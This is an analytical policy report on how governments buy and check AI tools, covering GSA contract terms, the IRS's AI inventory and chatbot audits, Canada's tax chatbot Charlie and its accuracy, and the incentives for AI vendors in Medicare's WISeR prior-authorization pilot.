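The final text lets the government suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft had tied suspension to performance problems. But if the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the tool only up to 25% of the affected order's value, or 25 cents on a one-dollar order.

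### A hypothetical purchase

Suppose a benefits agency uses a GSA contract to buy a $2 million tool that reads claims and recommends whether to pay them. The agency receives 100,000 claims a year, and the tool's recommendation is wrong for 5,000 (5%) of them, but nobody knows this yet.

The vendor first demonstrates the tool on 20 claims. Even if these are a random sample, a tool with a 5% error rate has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of making no errors. The documents the vendor supplies under M-26-04 contain general scores at best. A careful manager could ask for a bigger test, but has no evidence of a problem.

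The agency should learn the error rate when it compares bids. It could test each tool on 400 past claims that experienced staff have decided again. If a tool's true error rate were 5%, the agency would expect about 20 mistakes, enough to estimate the rate at roughly 3% to 8%. The contracting officer, who signs for the government, could then choose another bidder or negotiate a limit on errors. However, the agency could also decide that such a test is not practicable, perhaps because nobody has time to decide 400 claims again.

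In that case, the next opportunity is the test before deployment, one of the minimum practices in M-25-21. The official who accepts the risk can refuse to launch the tool, but by then the agency has signed the contract. If the contract sets no limit on errors, the vendor may reasonably reply that it delivered what the agency ordered. The government can still end the contract for its own convenience, though it generally has to pay for work already done.

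If the agency launches the tool anyway, its first quarterly check comes after about 25,000 claims and 1,250 wrong recommendations. The agency can suspend the tool immediately under GSA's clause. The vendor does not have to send a seven-day notice, because the tool's error rate has not risen from its initial 5%.

If the agency has no working check, it will depend on appeals. A claimant can challenge the agency's decision but has no rights under the contract and will probably not know the vendor exists.

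The agency would bear most of the cost of a late discovery. It would have to pay staff to correct the decisions. Even if it terminated the contract for cause, GSA's cap would limit what it could recover for removing the tool to $500,000. Claimants would have to wait for their money, and would never be paid if the agency did not find their cases.

A 5% error rate may still be acceptable. If staff working alone get 8% of claims wrong, the tool could spare thousands of people a mistake, provided that its errors are no more harmful and that officials catch some of them. OMB recommends that agencies consider comparative effectiveness when they review a tool's value, but it does not require them to measure how well their staff did without the tool. Without that figure, the contracting officer cannot tell whether to reject the tool or buy it quickly.

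### Would more proof shut out small firms?

Government buyers complain of delay. When the White House (2025) announced the two April memoranda, Greg Barbaccia, of the office of the federal chief information officer, blamed a widening gap in AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". If a good tool would shorten the wait for benefits, delaying it for a year of extra testing also harms the people who are waiting.

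Sellers worry more about the cost of compliance. A small company may have to recover the cost of lawyers and documentation from its first contract, while a large one can spread it over hundreds. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, asked GSA for a phased timetable and lighter burdens. Even after the final revisions, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that parts of the clause could make it harder for technology companies to enter the public-sector market.

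These arguments are fair against long questionnaires but weaker against testing. Under M-25-22 the agency supplies the test cases and can run the test itself, so a small vendor mainly has to provide access. The vendor may even benefit, because it can use a good result on 400 real claims to compete with a larger rival's reputation. The burden falls on the agency instead, and a small agency may not have the staff to do the testing.

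The companies' reported objections to GSA's drafts were also mostly about other matters. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major concerns about the possible exclusion of open-source AI and about the unbiased AI principles. PSC focused on data ownership, the clause's scope and duties passed down to subcontractors. GSA could therefore have met many of these objections and still required an error rate for each high-impact tool.

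## The US tax agency's AI tools

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects federal taxes in the United States. In 2026, GAO audited the agency's use of AI once, and its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), did so twice. Together, the audits show that the IRS adopted AI quickly and then lost many of the people who checked it.

### Growth of the inventory

The IRS reported 10 AI use cases in August 2022. Its internal inventory listed 126 by June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and hundreds by September 2026, Cohn reports. The growth up to 2025 partly reflected better record-keeping, since the IRS had started 42 of the 126 before June 2022. Counted by start date, the number of use cases roughly tripled in three years, not including projects the IRS has since dropped. Only 49 of the 126 were in operation.

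| Purpose | Use cases | In operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal efficiency | 59 | 14 | Reading paper forms, rewriting old computer code |
| Tax compliance and fraud | 43 | 18 | Scoring returns for audit, spotting identity theft |
| Taxpayer services | 24 | 17 | Voicebots, chatbots, simplifying tax notices |
| All | 126 | 49 | |

Most of the compliance tools score tax returns by risk, and an official then decides whether to audit. Taxpayers are more likely to deal directly with one of the 11 voicebots, which answer questions by phone, or the two chatbots. Sessions with these bots rose from about 5 million in the 2024 filing season to nearly 25 million in 2025.

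The public can see only part of this list. The IRS had marked 65 of the 126 uses as sensitive or as exempt research. The Treasury Department, which publishes the inventory for the IRS, included only 25 of the other 61 in January 2026. GAO (2026) filled some of the gap with details of 57 uses.

### Staff cuts and assurance

The IRS started most of these tools while its budget was growing. Congress gave it about $79 billion in extra funding in 2022 but has since withdrawn about two-thirds of that. Between January and May 2025, the workforce fell from about 103,000 to 77,000, according to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026).

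Officials then looked to AI to make up for the missing staff. In August 2025, Treasury's chief information officer told IT staff that "reflexive AI usage" was now "a baseline expectation". Money (2026) reports that the IRS plans to use more AI and fewer human auditors. The agency's chief is promoting an "AI-first IRS", according to Heckman (2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*).

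But the cuts also removed people who built and checked the AI. GAO found that the research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI. The team that oversees AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its employees and contractors. It stopped reviewing the quality of inventory entries and began accepting incomplete ones, partly because it was short-staffed.

The IRS also set up a team of specialists in 2024 to review each tool before deployment. It suspended these reviews in March 2025, citing changes in federal rules, which left the units that wanted the tools responsible for overseeing them. It restored central review in February 2026, but only for high-impact tools.

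Losing tax auditors also makes the models harder to test. A model that selects returns for audit is trained on the results of past audits, and testers need new results to check whether it still chooses well. If Congress changes a tax credit and the IRS then audits few of the people who claim it, the agency may not notice that the model's scores have become unreliable. In May 2025 one team could not validate a new tool because there were too few staff to collect the audit results.

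The cuts also slowed AI adoption. A team under the chief technology officer lost half its staff and paused or suspended support for 10 of 11 AI projects. Heckman (2026) reports in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* that the IRS has since hired more than 4,000 people and that TIGTA considers its headcount "consistent with historical staffing" levels. However, TIGTA also found that many experienced employees had left, and new employees may not know enough tax law to recognise when an AI tool gives a wrong answer.

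### GAO's audit of March 2026

GAO examined the IRS's AI inventory and how the agency manages AI, but did not measure how often any tool was wrong. It found that 62 inventory entries each had at least one defect. More than a quarter of the use cases had no stated benefit, so it would be hard to judge later whether those tools had delivered one. IRS officials expect this to improve because OMB now asks for the benefit in a separate field.

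Errors in the inventory can disrupt the checks. In autumn 2024 the IRS was using deployment dates from the inventory to decide which tools to review before an OMB deadline. Some dates were wrong, and the agency corrected them only after GAO pointed out the errors.

GAO and the IRS disagreed about what counts as one use case. The IRS had built a model to help select returns for research audits, and two other units had begun using it to pick taxpayers who might have underpaid. The IRS kept all three uses in one entry because they had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries because each use has its own risks and benefits. GAO has the better argument on reliability, because a model's precision depends on how common underpayment is in the group it scores.

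Some tools were missing from the inventory. The Criminal Investigation unit had several contractor-supplied AI tools that gather online information to build criminal cases. The unit's officials said OMB's earlier instructions had been unclear about commercial products, and that listing the tools might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven to the inventory. The IRS had also omitted AI used by ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, because the officials responsible for the contract did not know the company used AI.

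These omissions matter because the governance team cannot apply safeguards to tools it does not know about. About 80% of the listed use cases involved contractors, and a procurement official said the agency had not examined thousands of contract documents for AI. In an earlier evaluation, TIGTA had already obtained several IRS lists of AI projects that did not match.

GAO also found that the IRS had not worked out which AI skills it needed or how to replace those it had lost. An official said the agency could not plan for this until it and Treasury finished their strategic plans.

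GAO made eight recommendations:

- identify the missing skills and plan how to fill the gaps;
- check the quality of inventory entries;
- improve the instructions for completing them;
- make clear to staff that contractors' tools and law enforcement tools belong in the inventory;
- search existing contracts for AI;
- coordinate between units, which had bought at least six tools for reading paper tax forms;
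- report how each use case serves the agency's goals;
- measure what each use case achieves.

The IRS agreed with all eight recommendations and described steps it had taken or planned to take. Its February 2026 policy already covers contractors' tools and sensitive uses more clearly. The last recommendation could produce useful evidence, but GAO gave staff time saved as an example of a measure, and a tool can save time while making more mistakes.

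### The June 2026 audit of the chatbot

TIGTA's June report covers a chatbot for people who owe tax or have not filed a return, and the live chat with IRS employees that can follow it. The chatbot gives preprogrammed responses and does not use generative AI, so its faults are evidence about the agency rather than about what AI can do in late 2026.

The IRS launched the chatbot in 2021 and made the live chat permanent in June 2025. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that the IRS had never assessed the accuracy or effectiveness of either and had no performance measures for them. Officials had linked a fall in phone calls to the chatbots but had no analysis to support this.

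The IRS's statistics were also unreliable. They showed one employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allowed only three. At the end of a session, the chatbot asked users whether its information had been helpful and thanked them for feedback that would improve the service, but officials said they neither collected nor reviewed the answers.

TIGTA ran its own test of the chatbot in March 2025. TIGTA followed 206 paths through the menus and found that 29 of them (14%) contained responses that needed improvement, such as a broken link or a form without instructions. It also typed 53 terms into the search box, and 44 of them (83%) failed. For example, the chatbot did not recognise "Debit Card", and it answered some terms with programming code.

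The 83% figure is based on terms that auditors chose, and many users may have clicked through the menus without typing anything, so it does not measure the share of taxpayers who received a wrong answer. Most of the faults TIGTA describes are useless answers, which are less dangerous than false ones because the user can see that something has gone wrong.

The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and said it had corrected the broken links and search terms. On performance measures, it promised only to evaluate the available data, identify potential measures and then make recommendations. Until it adopts a measure, the IRS will not know whether the chatbot fails on other terms.

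The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) did not test the voicebots, which are 11 of the IRS's 13 bots. If 1% of the 25 million sessions in 2025 misled a taxpayer, that would be 250,000 sessions.

The IRS could find out fairly cheaply how often its voicebots make errors. For another audit, TIGTA listened to 200 recordings of calls to IRS employees and found that about a quarter of callers to two phone lines had received poor service, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. If reviewers checked 200 random voicebot sessions and found errors in 10% of them, they could estimate the true rate at roughly 6% to 14%. They could also compare the voicebots with employees, who evidently make mistakes too. Canada's auditor general has already tested that country's tax chatbot by asking it questions.

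### Missing documents or missing tests

In its September report, TIGTA examined five high-impact use cases. Only one had any documents describing how staff had tested it, according to Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Managers told TIGTA that staff had checked the data for the agency's AI and judged whether it was suitable. They acknowledged that better records would help but had not made documentation a priority.

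If the managers are right, the IRS carried out the checks but failed to keep records of them. GAO's audit gives this some support, because IRS policy in 2024 and 2025 required teams to report figures on each model's technical performance. TIGTA did not conclude that the checks had never happened. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

However, the managers were describing checks on the data that go into a model. A model can produce wrong results from good data, as wage averaging could in Michigan, so the IRS could have checked its data carefully without knowing how often a tool flags an honest taxpayer.

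An undocumented test is also much less useful. A reviewer cannot see how many returns the staff tested or whether those returns included people with unusual incomes, and nobody can repeat the test a year later to see whether performance has fallen. The IRS was especially exposed to this problem in 2025, because the details of an undocumented test are lost when the employees who remember them leave.

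By contrast, the IRS had never measured the chatbot's accuracy, so better filing would not have supplied the missing test results.

The IRS agreed with the September recommendations and said it had already introduced standard procedures for checking data. It also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact AI "as of November 2026", about seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to complete them or stop using the tools. It is unclear whether the IRS kept its promise. Treasury's next public inventory should help settle this, though it may leave out sensitive tools.

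### How an error reaches a taxpayer

A wrong audit selection starts with a risk score that is too high. If the reviewing official accepts the score, the taxpayer receives a letter asking for records and may spend months finding receipts or pay an accountant to reply. A taxpayer who does not answer can get a tax bill even if the return was correct.

Taxpayers generally cannot appeal being selected for an audit, only the audit's result. If the IRS proposes more tax, they can take the case to its Independent Office of Appeals. They also usually have 90 days from a formal notice to ask the US Tax Court to decide the case before they pay. Both can correct a wrong bill, but taxpayers whose audits end with no change usually get no compensation for their time and expenses.

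A TIGTA report from May 2025 found that the models the IRS used to select returns for audit had led to a high percentage of audits with no change in tax, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes. Not all of these audits reflect model errors, because an official also approved the selection and the auditor may have missed something. But the IRS could use the results to estimate each model's precision and to improve it, as the report suggested. TIGTA still lists recommendations from that report as open.

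Fraud tools can affect people sooner. GAO found one that pauses a refund without human review if the return appears to involve identity theft. An employee then decides whether to release the money. Pausing first is defensible because the IRS may never recover a refund it has paid to a thief. But an honest taxpayer has to wait for the employee's decision.

The National Taxpayer Advocate told Congress that some people whose returns were frozen by IRS filters waited weeks or months for money they needed for rent or food, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*. She did not say how many of those filters used AI. Staff shortages can lengthen the wait. FedScoop reports that the IRS backlog grew from 1.9 million items to 2.4 million in the first weeks of the 2026 filing season, although it usually grows at that time of year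 and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration did not blame hiring shortfalls alone. Taxpayers whose returns are frozen can prove their identity or, in cases of hardship, ask the Taxpayer Advocate's office to intervene.

The IRS is now testing AI at a later stage of fraud cases. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an IRS director described a pilot in which an AI agent would "build a case" after other models had flagged a return, and a person would then decide. Human review may be a weak safeguard here, because if the agent leaves out a document in the taxpayer's favour, the official may never know it exists.

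A wrong chatbot answer is harder to trace. If a taxpayer follows one and files an incorrect return, the IRS may not send a notice for a year or more, and the taxpayer and the agency might not connect the mistake with the chatbot. The taxpayer can dispute the bill but generally still owes the correct tax plus interest, whatever the chatbot said.

A taxpayer who relies on wrong advice from an IRS chatbot can probably get relief only from the penalty. US law requires the IRS to cancel a penalty caused by wrong written advice from one of its employees, if the taxpayer asked in writing and supplied accurate information. This rule may not apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot is not an employee. The taxpayer can still ask for relief for reasonable cause, and a saved copy of the chat would help, though someone who spoke to a voicebot will probably not have one.

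## Canada's tax chatbot

In February 2020 the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), which collects taxes and pays benefits, launched Charlie, a chatbot that answered general tax questions. Five years later Canada's auditor general, Karen Hogan, reported that Charlie had answered most of her office's questions incorrectly. CRA staff had done even worse on personal tax questions. The agency had to decide what to do with an unreliable chatbot when its staff were also unreliable.

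### How Charlie worked

Charlie picked its answers from pre-written scripts, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). It could choose the wrong script or have none on the subject, but it could not invent a rule. A language model composes a new answer to each question, so it can handle unanticipated wording but may also state a rule that does not exist. Because Charlie was a simple system from 2020, its errors are evidence about the CRA, not about what AI can do in late 2026.

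*The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) reports that the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) had spent over 18 million Canadian dollars on Charlie since 2018–19, mostly on salaries. Users asked it over 18 million questions, so each question cost about a dollar. The IRS had never assessed its debt chatbot's accuracy, but the CRA had measured Charlie's. It told Parliament in December 2025 that the chatbot's "accuracy threshold" had at one time been 70%, which suggests that about three answers in ten were wrong.

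### The auditor general's test

Auditors made 167 calls to the Canada Revenue Agency's human agents between February and May 2025 for the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). They asked only general questions, which an agent can answer without opening the caller's file. They also listened to 153 recorded calls from the public, which included questions about callers' own accounts.

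| Share of accurate answers | Auditors' calls, general questions | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, account questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The auditors' own calls may have been harder because they were all about tax, while some members of the public only wanted contact details for another part of the agency. The 50% figure is also rough. It is probably based on about ten calls, since the auditors sampled 51 recordings on individual taxes and only about a fifth of all calls are general.

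The auditors asked Charlie just six questions, two on each of three subjects, and it got two right. Other publicly available AI tools, which the report does not name, got five of the same six right.

Six questions are too few to measure an error rate. Charlie answered two of the six correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy of about 4% to 78%. Even if its true accuracy were 70%, it would get two or fewer right in about 7% of such tests. The comparison with the other tools is somewhat more informative, since they must have been right on at least three questions that Charlie got wrong.

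Hogan told a parliamentary committee that Charlie did poorly on questions about business taxes because the CRA had given it information only about personal income tax (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*). The auditors did not publish which two questions it answered correctly. If both were about personal tax, Charlie made no mistakes in the one subject it was designed for.

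Hogan also said that Charlie was "a little more accurate" than an agent on personal taxes, the radio station CJME reported. But she was comparing Charlie's score across all three subjects with the agents' score in their worst subject. Weighting the three subjects equally, as in Charlie's test, gives the agents an average of about 42%, against Charlie's 33%. The audit therefore does not show that Charlie was better than the staff.

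### Why agents gave wrong answers

Hogan blamed the agents' errors on a lack of tools and on how the CRA evaluated its staff. Accuracy and completeness made up only 9% of an agent's performance score, while short calls and keeping to the schedule made up 45%. An agent who spent five more minutes checking a rule could lose more points for the longer call than they gained for the right answer.

The CRA checked agents' answers and had reported accuracy above 87% since 2019. The briefing notes in Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) say that its evaluators reviewed more than 130,000 recorded calls in 2024–25 and put accuracy at 94%. Wayne Long, the secretary of state responsible for the agency, preferred these reviews to Hogan's test. "I'd take the 100,000 sample over 167 any day," he said, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public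 Accounts' *Evidence* (2025).

Long was right that 167 calls cannot give a precise figure for an agency that answers 10 million a year. But if agents were right 90% of the time on the auditors' questions, a score as low as 17% would be practically impossible even in 20 calls. About 80% of the calls in the CRA's larger sample concerned a caller's own file, so that sample mostly measured something other than what the auditors tested. The CRA's evaluators also missed errors. They marked one call as accurate after assessing a single answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong.

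The auditors found that even when an evaluator noticed an error, the CRA did nothing to correct what it had told the caller. In July 2025 the agency also cut reviews from eight to five per agent each month, because it lacked the resources to continue at the earlier rate.

### Keep, withdraw or replace?

If Charlie really was right on a third of personal tax questions and agents on 17%, sending 1,000 of those questions to agents instead of Charlie would produce about 163 more wrong answers. Sending everyone to an agent would also lengthen the queue, and callers in 2024–25 already waited 31 minutes on average. The CRA had diverted another 8.6 million calls to its automated phone service without offering the caller an agent. On these assumptions, the agency should keep Charlie until it has something better.

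The argument for withdrawing Charlie is that its users had options other than a badly informed agent. Agents who were right half the time, as in the recorded calls, would answer 500 of the 1,000 questions correctly, and a public AI tool that was right five times out of six would answer 833. Other people would read the CRA's website or find no answer. People who know they have no answer may keep looking, but a wrong answer from the tax agency may lead them to file a wrong return.

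People also ask a chatbot questions that they would not have waited half an hour to ask staff. The chatbot can therefore mislead more people than the staff do, even if a smaller share of its answers are wrong.

Anatoliy Gruzd, who holds a research chair in privacy and digital technology, told CFJC Today that the CRA should find out why its agents make mistakes before it launches any major AI project. This is good advice if agents and chatbots rely on the same unclear guidance, but it would not have filled Charlie's gap on business taxes. Jasmin Manseau of the University of Ottawa suggested that public trust depends on reaching an accuracy of 70%, 80% or 90%, a standard a chatbot could miss even if it outperformed the staff.

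Replacing Charlie was probably the best choice, since the auditors' small test suggested that better tools already existed. In the meantime, the CRA could have restricted Charlie to personal tax and told people with business questions to look elsewhere. Hogan recommended none of these options. When Anthony Housefather, a member of Parliament, asked whether the CRA should eliminate Charlie, she called that "a management decision".

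### The 100-day plan and the new chatbot

On 2 September 2025, seven weeks before Hogan's report came out, the CRA started a 100-day plan to improve its service. By the plan's end in December, the agency had rehired or extended the contracts of about 1,250 employees. The share of callers who got through rose from 35% to more than 70%, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA responsiveness doubled as the 100-Day Service Improvement Plan reaches completion* (2025).

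The agency also expanded a generative AI chatbot, which had been answering the public's questions in beta since at least April. The CRA planned to let it draw on more than 18,000 web pages by early November, up from 6,000. Nardi reports that tests before the November release suggested an accuracy of "approximately 90%". The CRA told Parliament that it would have to review every transcript to determine exactly how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly.

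That is true of the exact number, but the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) could estimate it from a random sample, as the IRS could with its voicebots. The CRA would have to draw the sample promptly, because *CRA's online chat services* states that the agency keeps users' questions only temporarily. The page also warns users to "use this information at your own risk."

The chatbot answered more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). If the 90% accuracy figure held, about 66,000 of those answers were wrong. The agency's report on the tax season gives no accuracy figure for the chatbot, and it does not appear to have published one for live use since.

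The agency did give a figure for its human agents, telling CKOM, another radio station, that they had passed 90% after better training. But it had reported 94% for the year before, and the auditors got far worse results when they called at the end of that year and just after it. The new figure therefore does not show whether answers to general questions have improved.

The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), which runs the main federal website, tested a similar tool called AI Answers that uses only government web pages. It reported accuracy of 94%, 95% and 96.7% in three successive trials, the last of which covered 3,222 questions. The Canadian Digital Service (2025) reports that experts from the office and other departments checked 800 answers for one evaluation. About 22% of the trial questions concerned CRA services, so the tax agency could probably use the same method. The published averages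 do not show how accurate the tool was on tax questions.

A taxpayer who loses money because of wrong information from the CRA can ask it to cancel penalties and interest. The agency decides case by case.

### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada had rules for automated decisions before the recent push to adopt AI. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before using such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels.

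| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Peer review | Final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, brief and reversible | None | System may decide | None |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | System may decide | None |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A human | Head of the department |
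| IV | Very high and irreversible | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The department must publish the peer review, or a plain-language summary of it, before launch. The reviewers can be academics or researchers from outside government. Under OMB's M-25-21, by contrast, the whole review can stay inside the agency.

At every level, Canadian departments must also prepare tests for unfair bias, monitor outcomes and publish information on how effective the system is. But like M-25-21, the directive sets no minimum accuracy or minimum number of test cases.

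Canada's directive also covers some software that OMB leaves out. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system that only follows fixed rules is in scope if it replaces or assists an official's judgement. Michigan's MiDAS would probably have been in scope, because it inferred that people had committed fraud.

Neither Charlie nor its successor has to comply with the directive, because the law that created the CRA exempts the agency from it. The CRA could still adopt the directive's requirements by agreement with the Treasury Board Secretariat.

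Even without this exemption, a public tax chatbot would probably fall outside the directive. The guide excludes a chatbot that directs people to government websites but includes one that officials use to recommend a course of action. The CRA's new chatbot composes answers itself rather than just directing people to websites, but it does not decide anyone's tax bill or advise the official who does.

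This limit is reasonable to the extent that a directive covering every tool that gives information would require departments to assess many harmless search pages. But wrong advice can cause a person to lose a benefit or face a penalty, and there may be no formal decision to appeal. A narrower rule could require departments to publish accuracy figures for chatbots that answer questions about legal duties or payments, without imposing the directive's other procedures.

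### The federal AI strategy

The government launched a public register of its AI systems in November 2025 as part of its AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025–2027, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa counts 409 entries with 23 categories of information each and describes the data as "pretty rough". Officials had compiled this early version from existing documents and released it to gather comments.

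For the CRA, the budget may be a stronger reason to adopt AI than the strategy. The number of contact centre agents fell from 7,782 in 2022–23 to 4,547 in 2024–25, and the government then asked the agency to find further savings. The briefing notes list new technology as one way to do so and present chatbot sessions as a replacement for phone calls. The measures they list for the CRA to monitor under the 100-day plan are call volume, call length and processing speed, and do not include the chatbot's accuracy.

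Demand for the chatbot will probably grow. In June 2026 the taxpayers' ombudsperson, François Boileau, said the CRA could make better use of AI chatbots as long as humans still made decisions about tax accounts, according to The Canadian Press' *Watchdog says tax code is 'completely nuts' and calls for simplification, automation* (2026).

The government has promised a second version of the register by the end of 2026 and reported "substantial progress" in June. Its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* states that the register would show what quality assurance and success metrics each system has. A department could meet that commitment by describing its checks without publishing the results.

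## AI review of treatment requests in US Medicare

On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs public health insurance for older and disabled people, started a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In six states, technology companies use AI to review requests for 13 kinds of treatment, and they earn a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for treatment. CMS plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031.

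### Medicare before the pilot

In traditional Medicare, a doctor usually treats the patient before billing a regional contractor, a private insurer that processes claims for the government. The contractor can ask for medical records before paying but seldom does. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) cites an earlier finding that reviewers examined fewer than 1% of claims by hand.

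Under prior authorization, an insurer must approve a treatment before it will promise to pay for it. Before the WISeR pilot, traditional Medicare required this only for a short list of services, such as certain hospital outpatient procedures and repeated ambulance rides. Private Medicare Advantage plans, which people can choose instead of traditional Medicare, use prior authorization routinely. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls the pilot one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history.

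The six states are Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The treatments include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, some neck and knee surgery, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. In Washington, more than 18,600 people received one of these treatments through traditional Medicare in 2024, according to the *Snapshot Report* from Senator Maria Cantwell's office.

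### From request to decision

A doctor in a pilot state who plans one of these treatments can send a request and the patient's records to the vendor, directly or through the regional contractor. CMS describes prior authorization as optional because the doctor can instead treat the patient and submit a claim. The vendor then reviews that claim before Medicare pays, so GAO called doctors' participation "largely involuntary".

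The vendor compares the request with Medicare's published coverage rules. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), software may approve a request on its own, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. The vendor has three days to reply.

After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. The doctor can also provide the treatment anyway and bill Medicare. The regional contractor must then deny the claim, and the doctor or patient can appeal. But the doctor has to warn the patient before treatment that Medicare will probably not pay, and some patients will decline the treatment as a result.

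The clinician's review protects patients only if the clinician judges each case independently, and automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, may make that difficult. Outsiders cannot tell how often the clinicians overrule the software.

### How vendors earn money

CMS pays the regional contractors for what their reviews cost. It pays WISeR vendors a share of the spending that their denials avoid. For each denial that stands, a vendor receives

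payment = *s* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *q*.

Here *s* is the vendor's share, *p* is the average amount Medicare paid in the region for claims that included the treatment, *d* is the proportion of such claims that the regional contractors used to deny, and *q* is an adjustment for quality. The vendor earns nothing for approving a request.

The share can be as much as 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group quoted by Courthouse News. The EFF sued CMS for records about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduced about 1,000 pages of them. EFF found that one of these records, a guide for vendors, sets the payment reduction for a low quality score at only 5–10%.

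Suppose the average claim is $1,000, the vendor's share is 20%, and the regional contractors used to deny 3% of claims. Each denial that stands then earns the vendor $1,000 × 0.97 × 0.20 = $194.

| Situation | Denials that stand | Vendor's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Full quality score | 1,000 | $194,000 |
| Low score, 5% cut | 1,000 | $184,300 |
| Low score, 10% cut | 1,000 | $174,600 |
| Full score, one denial reversed on appeal | 999 | $193,806 |
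| Full score, 100 denials reversed on appeal | 900 | $174,600 |
| Low score, 10% cut, but more denials | 1,200 | $209,520 |

If a patient wins an appeal, Medicare pays the $1,000 claim and CMS takes back the vendor's $194. The vendor then earns no more than it would have from an approval, but it pays no fine. Lost appeals can also lower its quality score. Even so, a vendor with the worst score earns more if it increases the number of denials that stand by more than about 11% (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11).

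CMS has made careless denials less profitable in other ways. A vendor that repeatedly denies the same treatment for the same patient within 120 days receives only one payment. If the doctor resubmits the request, CMS can hold that payment for up to a year and will not pay it if the vendor then approves the request. Each denial also takes a clinician's time. A vendor therefore has little to gain by denying a request if the doctor will contest the denial.

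The company reviewing requests gains most from denials that nobody contests, whether or not they are correct. In Michigan, most fraud findings went unchallenged. If a WISeR patient gives up on a $1,000 injection that Medicare should have covered, the payment formula still counts the $1,000 as a saving.

A reasonable argument for paying vendors this way is that a reviewer paid for its costs has no financial reason to look for waste, while under WISeR taxpayers owe the vendor nothing if it prevents no spending. Medicare already gives some auditors a share of the overpayments they recover. But those auditors examine bills after Medicare has paid them, so their mistakes do not stop a patient from getting treatment. In July 2025, before CMS had chosen any vendors, the American Medical Association warned the agency of a "clear risk" that vendors would deny necessary care in pursuit of savings.

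### Evidence required before launch

CMS asked companies to describe how they would "verify, validate, secure and regulate" their software and manage the adverse effects of automation. In the request for applications, CMS set no minimum accuracy and did not ask for an error rate, though it did ask each company to estimate how much money the company would save. Sixty-six companies applied and CMS chose six.

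CMS acknowledged that the evidence for using AI in this work was "nascent". It cited a Massachusetts insurer whose tool handled 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time, which measures speed, not accuracy. It also cited a study in which a model's recommendations on one kind of spinal surgery closely matched those of a group of physicians. The study is better evidence, but it covers only one operation and does not show how well the six vendors' software works.

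The plans for collecting evidence after launch were more thorough. CMS said it would audit whether vendors' decisions followed Medicare's rules, track processing times and appeal results, survey doctors and patients, and watch for increases in hospital admissions or deaths. It also promised an independent evaluation. It is unclear whether the safeguards in M-25-21 apply, because that memorandum exempts some pilots and the health department published no inventory update in April 2026.

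Vendors had little time to prepare. CMS announced them on 6 November 2025, eight weeks before the launch, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS that it would have to start with incomplete software that it had not fully tested. According to EFF, the company blamed changing requirements, unclear governance and a lack of time for complete tests with doctors' offices. CMS would not postpone the start, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which it called "the only path available".

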